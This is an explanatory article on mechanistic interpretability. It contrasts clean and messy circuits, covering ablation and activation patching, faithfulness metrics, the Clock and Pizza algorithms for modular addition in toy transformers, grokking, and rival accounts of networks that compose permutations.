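# Clean and messy circuits in toy models and large language models

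## What is a circuit, and what would make one clean?

A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out one behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the name that completes a sentence. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network implements. Nobody writes that algorithm beforehand. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the outputs are good, so researchers have to start from the finished weights.

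Research on circuits in small networks trained on a single artificial task has sometimes found an algorithm short enough to print on a page. In language models, it has more often produced a partial account with many parts. The size and source of this contrast depend a good deal on what counts as a circuit and what "clean" means.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at each token's position. Every layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Each of these parts takes the current sum as its input, computes something, and adds the result back:

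new sum = old sum + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, then brings over a weighted mixture of what their residual streams hold. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and contributes to the block's output in proportion to the result. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 4.0 means one token is about 55 times as probable as the other under the model.

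A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a name having already occurred. *Zoom In*, the 2020 article by Olah and colleagues that set out much of this vocabulary, treats features as directions, meaning particular combinations of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case, the direction lies along one neuron, and a researcher can learn what the neuron represents by looking at the inputs that activate it. Many neurons are harder to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A neuron that was active on both French text and closing brackets would be an example. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

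### Nodes and edges

To isolate a circuit, researchers first represent the whole model as a graph. The nodes are the model's parts, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output can affect the second. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Its graph therefore has 156 nodes, plus the input and the output. The residual stream carries every output forward, so a node in layer 2 has edges to nodes in layer 9 as well as layer 3. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of this model with about 32,500 edges.

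A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that someone claims carries out one behaviour. Researchers choose what counts as a node. In *Zoom In* the nodes are features, while other researchers use whole attention heads, a head at one token position, or single neurons. The choice affects how small a circuit looks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits were about a hundred times smaller when the nodes were the neurons inside the MLP blocks than when they were the individual numbers in the blocks' outputs.

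### Removing and swapping parts

The graph shows which parts could affect one another. To find out which parts matter for a behaviour, researchers use ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and checking whether the model performs the behaviour less well. Later parts still need some input, so in practice researchers replace the contribution with another value.

Zero ablation replaces a part's activation with zeros. This is simple, but zero is not neutral, since later parts may depend on the part's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of texts, which erases whatever varies between those texts and keeps whatever they have in common. The average can still be a value that the part never produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives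 the example of activations that lie on the edge of a circle, so their mean is at the empty centre. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the part's activation on another real input. The same circuit can score quite differently under different replacements.

Activation patching is the more general technique of overwriting an activation with one saved from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the output of one MLP block with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the experiment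 doesn't identify the parts that handle these shared features. This selectivity is an advantage over plain ablation, which disturbs everything a part does at once.

Patching can go in either direction, and the results differ. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run shows whether the part is necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run shows whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If part C becomes active when either A or B does, corrupting only one of them changes nothing, so an experimenter who ablates parts one at a time will miss both. If C needs A and B together, restoring only one of them in a corrupted run achieves nothing, so restoring parts one at a time will miss both.

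### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual standards for judging a circuit come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small chooses the next word after openings like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here, the right answer is "Mary", and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This task, indirect object identification, has since become the most common test case in the field.

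Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, measure the score that remains, and place it on a scale between the fully ablated model and the full one:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

In an invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4.0, the fully ablated model's is 0, and the circuit's is 3.6. Faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4.0, or 90 percent. If the ablated model's logit difference were 1.0, the same circuit would score 2.6 / 3.0, or 87 percent. A score of 90 percent can also hide a larger gap than one might expect. Here, the full model gives the right name about 55 times the probability of the wrong one, while the circuit gives it about 37 times. Faithfulness can also exceed 100 percent, because some parts of a model reduce the logit difference,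 and a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger one than the full model.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full model, without using the ablated baseline. The model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87 percent of the model's.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Even a highly faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose a model has two identical copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one copy is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model, then checking whether the two still behave alike. In this example, removing the circuit's copy leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model carries on as before. Their own circuit held up when they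 removed parts at random, but a search for the most damaging removals found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56. Arora and colleagues use a simpler check. They ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and measure how much of the behaviour survives, which should ideally be none.

A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing it does not need, but the literature has no single definition of what a circuit needs. Wang and colleagues include a node if removing it has a clear effect once some other set of nodes has been removed. Under that rule, both copies in the imagined model belong in the circuit. Many later researchers look for the smallest circuit that stays faithful, and would keep only one copy. When a model does the same job twice, a complete circuit therefore differs from the smallest faithful one, and a reported size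 means little unless the reader knows which one the researcher was looking for.

### Five properties of a clean circuit

A fully clean circuit is small, faithful, made of parts with describable roles, separate from the circuits for other tasks, and the only circuit for its own task. Researchers measure these properties in different ways, and a circuit can have some of them without the others.

A circuit's size is the number of nodes or edges it contains, or the share of the model's nodes or edges. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the smallest circuits with at least 85 percent faithfulness on ten tasks in five language models. On average, the circuits for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71 percent of the edges, and those for recalling an object's colour contained 3 percent. Shares can mislead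 when models differ in size, because the same mechanism can take up a smaller share of a bigger model. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, isolated the weights that predict the next token from the current token alone, and found that about 10 million of them were enough in both small and large models.

Describable roles are the hardest of the five to quantify. Researchers usually guess what a part does and then test the guess. Wang and colleagues proposed that certain heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they fed name tokens through those heads' weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

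Circuits are separate to the extent that those for different tasks don't overlap. The common measure of overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Hanna and colleagues found a median of 0.11 between tasks. They also ran each circuit on the other circuits' tasks, which can give a different result from counting shared edges. A circuit is unique if no other circuit in the model does the same task, so testing for uniqueness means searching for another one. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty on every edge they had already used. Both circuits chose the right name every time, and they shared 4.1 percent of their edges.

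*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example in which a circuit is small, perfectly faithful and easy to describe, but not unique. The network has two binary inputs, x and y, and six nodes. Its output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1, and 0 otherwise. Node 1 outputs y. Nodes 2 and 3 both output x. Nodes 4 and 5 both output 1 exactly when x and y differ, and node 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs y. Keeping only node 1 gives the same output on every input, and so does keeping only nodes 2 and 4, or only nodes 3 and 5. These three circuits have no node in common, and the network's behaviour gives no basis for calling one of them the real one.

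Language models provide less artificial examples. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied two tasks that Llama 3.1 8B handles in different ways: addition, and recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. They then ran the search on an equal mixture of the two tasks and got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. This circuit was faithful to both tasks, but most of its edges came from one or other of the two separate circuits, so it combined two mechanisms and its good scores did not show this.

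Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models of three to four billion parameters pick up an invented labelling scheme from examples in the prompt. They could say what each group of heads does. One group, for instance, fetches the labels of examples that resemble the new sentence. But the circuit was not compact. In Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, many heads shared the work and no single head was necessary. Ablating the most important one lowered the log-probability margin of the right label by 0.14, while ablating twenty of the label-fetching heads together lowered it by 0.74.

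### Toy models and language models

A toy model is a small network that researchers train on a narrow, usually synthetic task so that they can study it completely. It may have one or two layers and do nothing except add numbers or sort a list. Large language models, by contrast, learn to predict the next token of ordinary text. GPT-2 small is one of these, though it is small by present standards. Hanna and colleagues worked with models of two to eight billion parameters, the largest their methods could handle given limits on memory and computing power.

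Besides being smaller, a toy model has often learned only one task, and its possible inputs may be few enough to test them all. Indirect object identification is a tiny part of what GPT-2 small does, and researchers study it with sentences they generate from a handful of templates. Some of a circuit's apparent untidiness may come from this narrow focus. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but more likely to produce parts that look redundant when only one subtask is examined, since two heads that do the same thing on fifteen sentence templates may do different things elsewhere.

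Training also differs. The builder of a toy model chooses the data, the penalties on large weights and when to stop, sometimes with a readable result in mind, whereas a circuit researcher usually studies a language model as its developer trained it. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, other heads copied the name instead, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so favors networks with backup components. If they are right, this messiness came from a training setting, and a toy model trained with dropout might show it too.

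## What does a clean circuit in a toy model look like?

The standard example of a clean circuit adds two numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found it in a one-layer transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 60 + 70 is 17 rather than 130. Hours on a clock face start again after 12 in the same way, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. For this reason, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the algorithm the Clock.

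### The task and the network

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest, so they could check its behaviour on every possible input. Each prompt has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. The network has four attention heads and one MLP block of 512 neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

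Some of the training choices made the network easier to read. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers. They also used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer). They set the weight decay to 1, a hundred times their optimiser's default, and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

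### Adding by rotating

The network represents each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to ka/113 of a full turn. Adding the angles for two numbers and dropping any complete turns gives the angle for their sum modulo 113. The computation takes four steps, where w is 2πk/113.

1. The embedding, a table that turns each token into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda pointed out that this is easy to learn. The table needs only 113 values of each wave, so the network never has to learn the sine function in general.

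2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine the two inputs:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

   Nanda called this the hard part, because it involves multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b.

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

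For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights and compute this step with only a weighted sum.

4. The network adds up these cosines over a handful of frequencies. The total is the logit of c.

The main network in the paper used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take a = 60 and b = 70. At frequency 14, the number 60 sits at 156 degrees and 70 at 242 degrees. They add up to 398 degrees, which is the same as 38 degrees. The answer 17 also sits at 38 degrees, so the difference is zero and its cosine is 1. The answer 18 sits at 83 degrees, about 45 degrees away, and gets a cosine of 0.71. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the scores are:

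| Frequency | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

The answer 33 is the closest competitor, tied with 1. Any one frequency would also pick out the right answer, but by a small margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same answer gets −0.990, so adding the two cosines rules it out. The real network also multiplies each cosine by its own coefficient, which spreads the logits much further apart than in the table. Its loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which means it typically gives the right answer all but about one part in four million of the probability.

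### How well the evidence fits

Nanda told AXRP that he spent a week and a half studying the weights before he worked out the algorithm, and another week or two refining it. The main clue is that almost everything in the network is periodic. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of 113 values as a sum of waves at 56 possible frequencies, and an arbitrary list would usually need all 56. The embedding had sizeable components at only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

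The neurons divide up by frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variance in the neuron's activation. The weights from the neurons to the logits depend almost entirely on ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the waves the algorithm predicts explain 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the activations along these directions. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

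A good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed them:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

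Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Keeping only those directions slightly improved its performance. Removing any single key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks with 20 percent dropout instead of weight decay, the result was less tidy, with eight or nine key frequencies and cosines that explained only 71 to 74 percent of the variance in the logits. This result is relevant to Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout causes redundancy in GPT-2 small. Nanda and colleagues suspected that dropout makes redundancy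 necessary, but also that these networks had not trained for long enough.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The network took time to learn the Clock. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100 percent. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much of it was already there. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the Clock improves, even if the rest of the network is still spoiling the answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the Clock for pairs that it had previously memorised. These measures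 divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. The network is storing answers and makes no use of the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall and the weights shrink. Training and test loss barely move, so none of this is visible from outside.
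- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrink sharply, the embedding and output weights become concentrated on fewer frequencies, and the test loss suddenly drops.

Weight decay is the likely cause. For the same training loss, the Clock needs smaller weights than a memorised list of answers, so once it works, the memorised part adds more to the weight penalty than it takes off the training loss. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok, and in a typical run without it the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that no Clock formed. The amount of data also matters. Networks trained on 60 percent of the pairs or more generalised immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20 percent had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), later researchers developed this into a theory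 of competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when its training continues on too little data.

This circuit therefore looks so clean in large part because of cleanup. Shortly before epoch 9,400, the network already contained a working version of the Clock, but it was much messier. It also contained the memorised answers and still got most unseen pairs wrong.

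*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the circuit becomes clean in single neurons, using a simpler network without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which grow side by side. One comes to dominate, usually the one that starts out largest and has the best-aligned input and output waves, because it grows exponentially faster than the others. When the network is trained on only some of the pairs, traces of the losing frequencies remain and help it memorise those pairs. Weight decay then prunes these traces, and the test loss falls.

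### What the original account left open

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, fairly describes the addition algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but the network itself is less completely understood. The single-frequency formulas fit 79 of the 512 neurons less well, and 5 percent of the variance in the logits lies outside the five cosines. Nanda also told AXRP that he and his colleagues had not rigorously explained why the test loss drops so suddenly. He was unsure whether the Clock grows alongside the memorised answers or takes over the same weights. Restricted loss also keeps falling during cleanup, so circuit formation and cleanup are not fully separate.

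The largest gap was in the second step, the multiplication. The attention heads do some of it. Each head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight, and in two of the four heads both factors are waves of the same frequency, so the head's output contains products of sines and cosines. (The other two heads seem only to amplify the embedding.) The MLP block does the rest. Nanda and colleagues identified the waves that go into the block and the waves that come out, but they did not explain how its ReLUs, none of which can multiply two numbers, turn the input waves into the output waves. Their evidence on this point came from running the block on all 12,769 inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, objected that such a check treats the block as a black box and becomes impossible when there are too many inputs to try.

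### The MLP block as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues studied a network similar to the original one, but it adds modulo 59 and its attention weights are fixed at one half, so the heads can only average the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm used by such networks the Pizza algorithm. Averaging two points on a circle gives a point halfway between them, at the angle w(a + b)/2, where w is now 2πk/59. Computing the output requires the angle w(a + b), so the MLP block has to double the angle.

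Every neuron has a phase φ, an angle by which its wave is shifted. Leaving aside a scaling factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). It then contributes to the logit of c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, and Yip and colleagues found this relation in the trained weights almost exactly. They also found that the phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many such neurons, the sum over neurons would become an integral with a simple solution:

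∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score needed for the third step of the Clock. A real network has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up thin rectangles, as students do to estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The product appears only in the sum of these rectangles, and no individual neuron multiplies anything.

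In the main network, the rectangles missed the true integral by 3 to 5 percent of its average size. Yip and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the inputs. This limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 percent, because they could not account efficiently for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. Still, a limit below 100 percent means that the explanation gives some information about the block's behaviour on every input.

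The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output, except for neurons dominated by a constant. Those 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total. For 82 percent of these frequencies, the measured errors were all below 0.1, compared with an average size of about 0.85 for the integral.

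He and colleagues reached a similar explanation for their network, which adds modulo 23. They split each neuron's contribution into a signal, which peaks at the right answer, and noise terms that depend on the neuron's phase. Most of the noise cancels when the phases are spread evenly around the circle. For a version of the network that squares its inputs instead of using ReLUs, they proved that two false peaks remain, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 5 + 9, these would be at 10 and 18. Their account also explains what happened when they replaced the ReLUs after training. With the absolute value or the square, the network still got every sum right, but with the cube its accuracy fell to 3.6 percent, about chance. A ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, and the first part cancels when the phases are balanced.

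The phases don't have to be evenly spaced. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU layer with random phases also gives the right sum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. None of this work analyzes the original network, in which attention does some of the multiplying, so the explanation of its MLP block depends on that network's resemblance to these simpler ones.

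### The Clock against the five properties

The Clock uses all four attention heads and at least 433 of the 512 neurons, so if the nodes are heads and neurons, the circuit is most of the network. It is small only when the nodes are directions, because the output needs just ten of the 512 directions available in the MLP block. Choosing those ten requires first knowing that the network works with waves.

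The circuit's faithfulness is about as high as it could be, since the formula does the task better than the network it came from. Most of the circuit's parts also have exact descriptions of their roles. The MLP block was the least understood part. Its full description came only in 2024 and applies most directly to a different network.

The Clock is separate from other mechanisms almost automatically, because the network learned only one task. It could overlap only with the memorised answers, and cleanup had largely removed those. But the frequencies within the circuit are also separate from one another. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of that frequency.

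The loss of 5.27 without the ten directions shows that the network has no backup elsewhere. But the Clock runs the same computation at five different frequencies, and each of them alone would give the right answer the highest score. The circuit needs all five to match the network's loss, but a smaller set might be enough to get the sums right. There could be several such sets, in which case the circuit would not be unique.

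## Do toy models always yield one tidy circuit?

Toy models do not always yield one tidy circuit. Some small networks solve modular addition with a method less reliable than the Clock, running several imperfect copies of that method in parallel. Others learn solutions that nobody has fully described. Researchers have also interpreted networks with the same design and task as using two different algorithms. Some of these differences disappeared under a better description of the networks, but others remain.

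### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm by comparing two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention, which only averages the two inputs. Both networks got every sum right and arranged the numbers on circles, but the one with constant attention did not use the Clock algorithm.

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the circle's centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. These lines divide the disc into slices, which explains the name. The MLP block then turns the midpoint into scores for the possible answers. For modulus p and frequency k, the logit of c is approximately:

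|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor on the right is the Clock's score. The factor on the left is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes the Pizza unreliable. This distance is 1 when a and b are equal, but it is close to 0 when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. All the scores then shrink towards zero and hardly differ from one answer to another.

The network runs the Pizza algorithm at several frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For two numbers that differ by 26, the midpoint is only 0.03 from the center on the main circle with frequency 17, but 0.53 and 0.34 from it on the other two main circles, with frequencies 3 and 44. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and the errors occurred at the differences the formula predicts.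 With all three main circles, accuracy was 91.4 percent. Each main circle also had a fainter companion, on which numbers that were nearly opposite on the main circle sat close together. With all six circles, accuracy was 100 percent. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the companions had formed early in training to handle these pairs and that weight decay had since shrunk them.

They used several measurements to tell the two algorithms apart:

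| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry is high if a small change to a's embedding affects the logits in the same way as the same change to b's. Averaging produces this symmetry, while multiplying generally doesn't. Constant attention makes the symmetry almost inevitable, however, so the logits are better evidence of which algorithm the network uses. Distance irrelevance is 0 if the right answer's logit depends only on the difference between a and b, as in the Pizza, and rises towards 1 as the difference matters less. When only one circle was left, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

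Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. By the study's strict standard, only 34 percent of one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

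### Two readings of the same permutation networks

A change to the network's design led to the Pizza method, but researchers also disagreed about networks of identical design that combine permutations. A permutation is a way of reordering items, and five items have 120 permutations. The network receives two of these and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. The permutations form what mathematicians call a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Addition modulo 113 is another example.

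In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for every group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c. The logit of c is the trace of this product, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The Clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

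Chughtai and colleagues' main network had 128 neurons in its hidden layer and used two representations. One has a single dimension and records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, called the standard representation, has four dimensions. Together, their traces explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the four-dimensional product from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. But when the researchers trained 50 networks from different starting weights, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. They concluded that the algorithm was universal but that the particular circuits were somewhat arbitrary.

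Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reproduced this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different mechanism. A coset is a set of permutations that share a property, such as putting item 5 first. In their account, each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to one that depends on the right, and the sum is zero exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's coset. An active neuron therefore rules out one placement of one item. There are 25 combinations of item and place, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single permutation.

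Stander and colleagues found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from the one-dimensional case. They argued that the logits resemble traces because counting the cosets that two permutations share gives a similar pattern. They also predicted that an absolute value would work better than a ReLU, because a ReLU outputs zero both for negative sums and for exact cancellation. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value in 128 trained networks lowered the average loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

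In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both sides had found real properties of single neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In the standard representation, the matrices rearrange five particular vectors, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. These neurons fit both earlier descriptions. The new account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. For example, another four-dimensional representation, which networks learn less often, needs at least 100 neurons for a complete circuit.

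Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. If an explanation is incomplete, its program must allow for whatever is unexplained and can guarantee little. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of 100 networks. The program based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them and took about a third of the time needed to try every input, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks. Many of these networks lacked the full structure. Some were missing neurons for certain pairs. Others combined the pairs inconsistently and had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. A tidy circuit was therefore common but far from guaranteed, even among networks with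 the same task, design and training method.

The dispute also shows that a successful intervention can prove little. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset experiments on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and they found effects in the same direction as before.

### Are the addition circuits really different?

Cosets also offer a way to reconcile the Clock with the Pizza. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number fits any such pair of remainders, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and their product is 91. Each list is a coset, so someone could add modulo 91 by finding the sum's coset for 7 and for 13 and taking the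 number they share.

This doesn't work for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks use an approximate version instead. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, numbers that are 8 apart have almost the same angle at frequency 14. If the right answer is 17, 1, 9, 25 and 33 score nearly as well. These five numbers form an approximate coset. At frequency 35, numbers that are 42 apart have almost the same angle, so 46, 59, 88 and 101 score nearly as well as 17. Only 17 is in both groups. But numbers outside a group can still score highly (33 scores 0.96 at frequency 35), so the network needs more frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from the rest.

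McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90 percent chance of scoring the correct answer above every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. They then trained networks with one to four layers, including the designs that Zhong and colleagues had used, and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and the researchers could replace the neurons with such waves without losing accuracy across a wide range of training settings. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use frequencies that matched them.

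On this account, the Clock and the Pizza carry out the same general procedure in two ways. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), goes further and denies that they are distinct circuits. If a network ran the Clock exactly as Zhong and colleagues described, all pairs with the same sum would reach the MLP block at the same point, and these points would form a circle, whereas the Pizza produces a filled disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock and found a disc. Two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. They concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

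If so, the MLP block does most of the multiplying even in networks with ordinary attention, and the heads do less than Nanda and colleagues thought, at least in networks like these. But the two kinds of network are not identical. The disc describes the neurons' inputs, while Zhong and colleagues measured the logits, where the difference between 0.17 and 0.85 is still unexplained.

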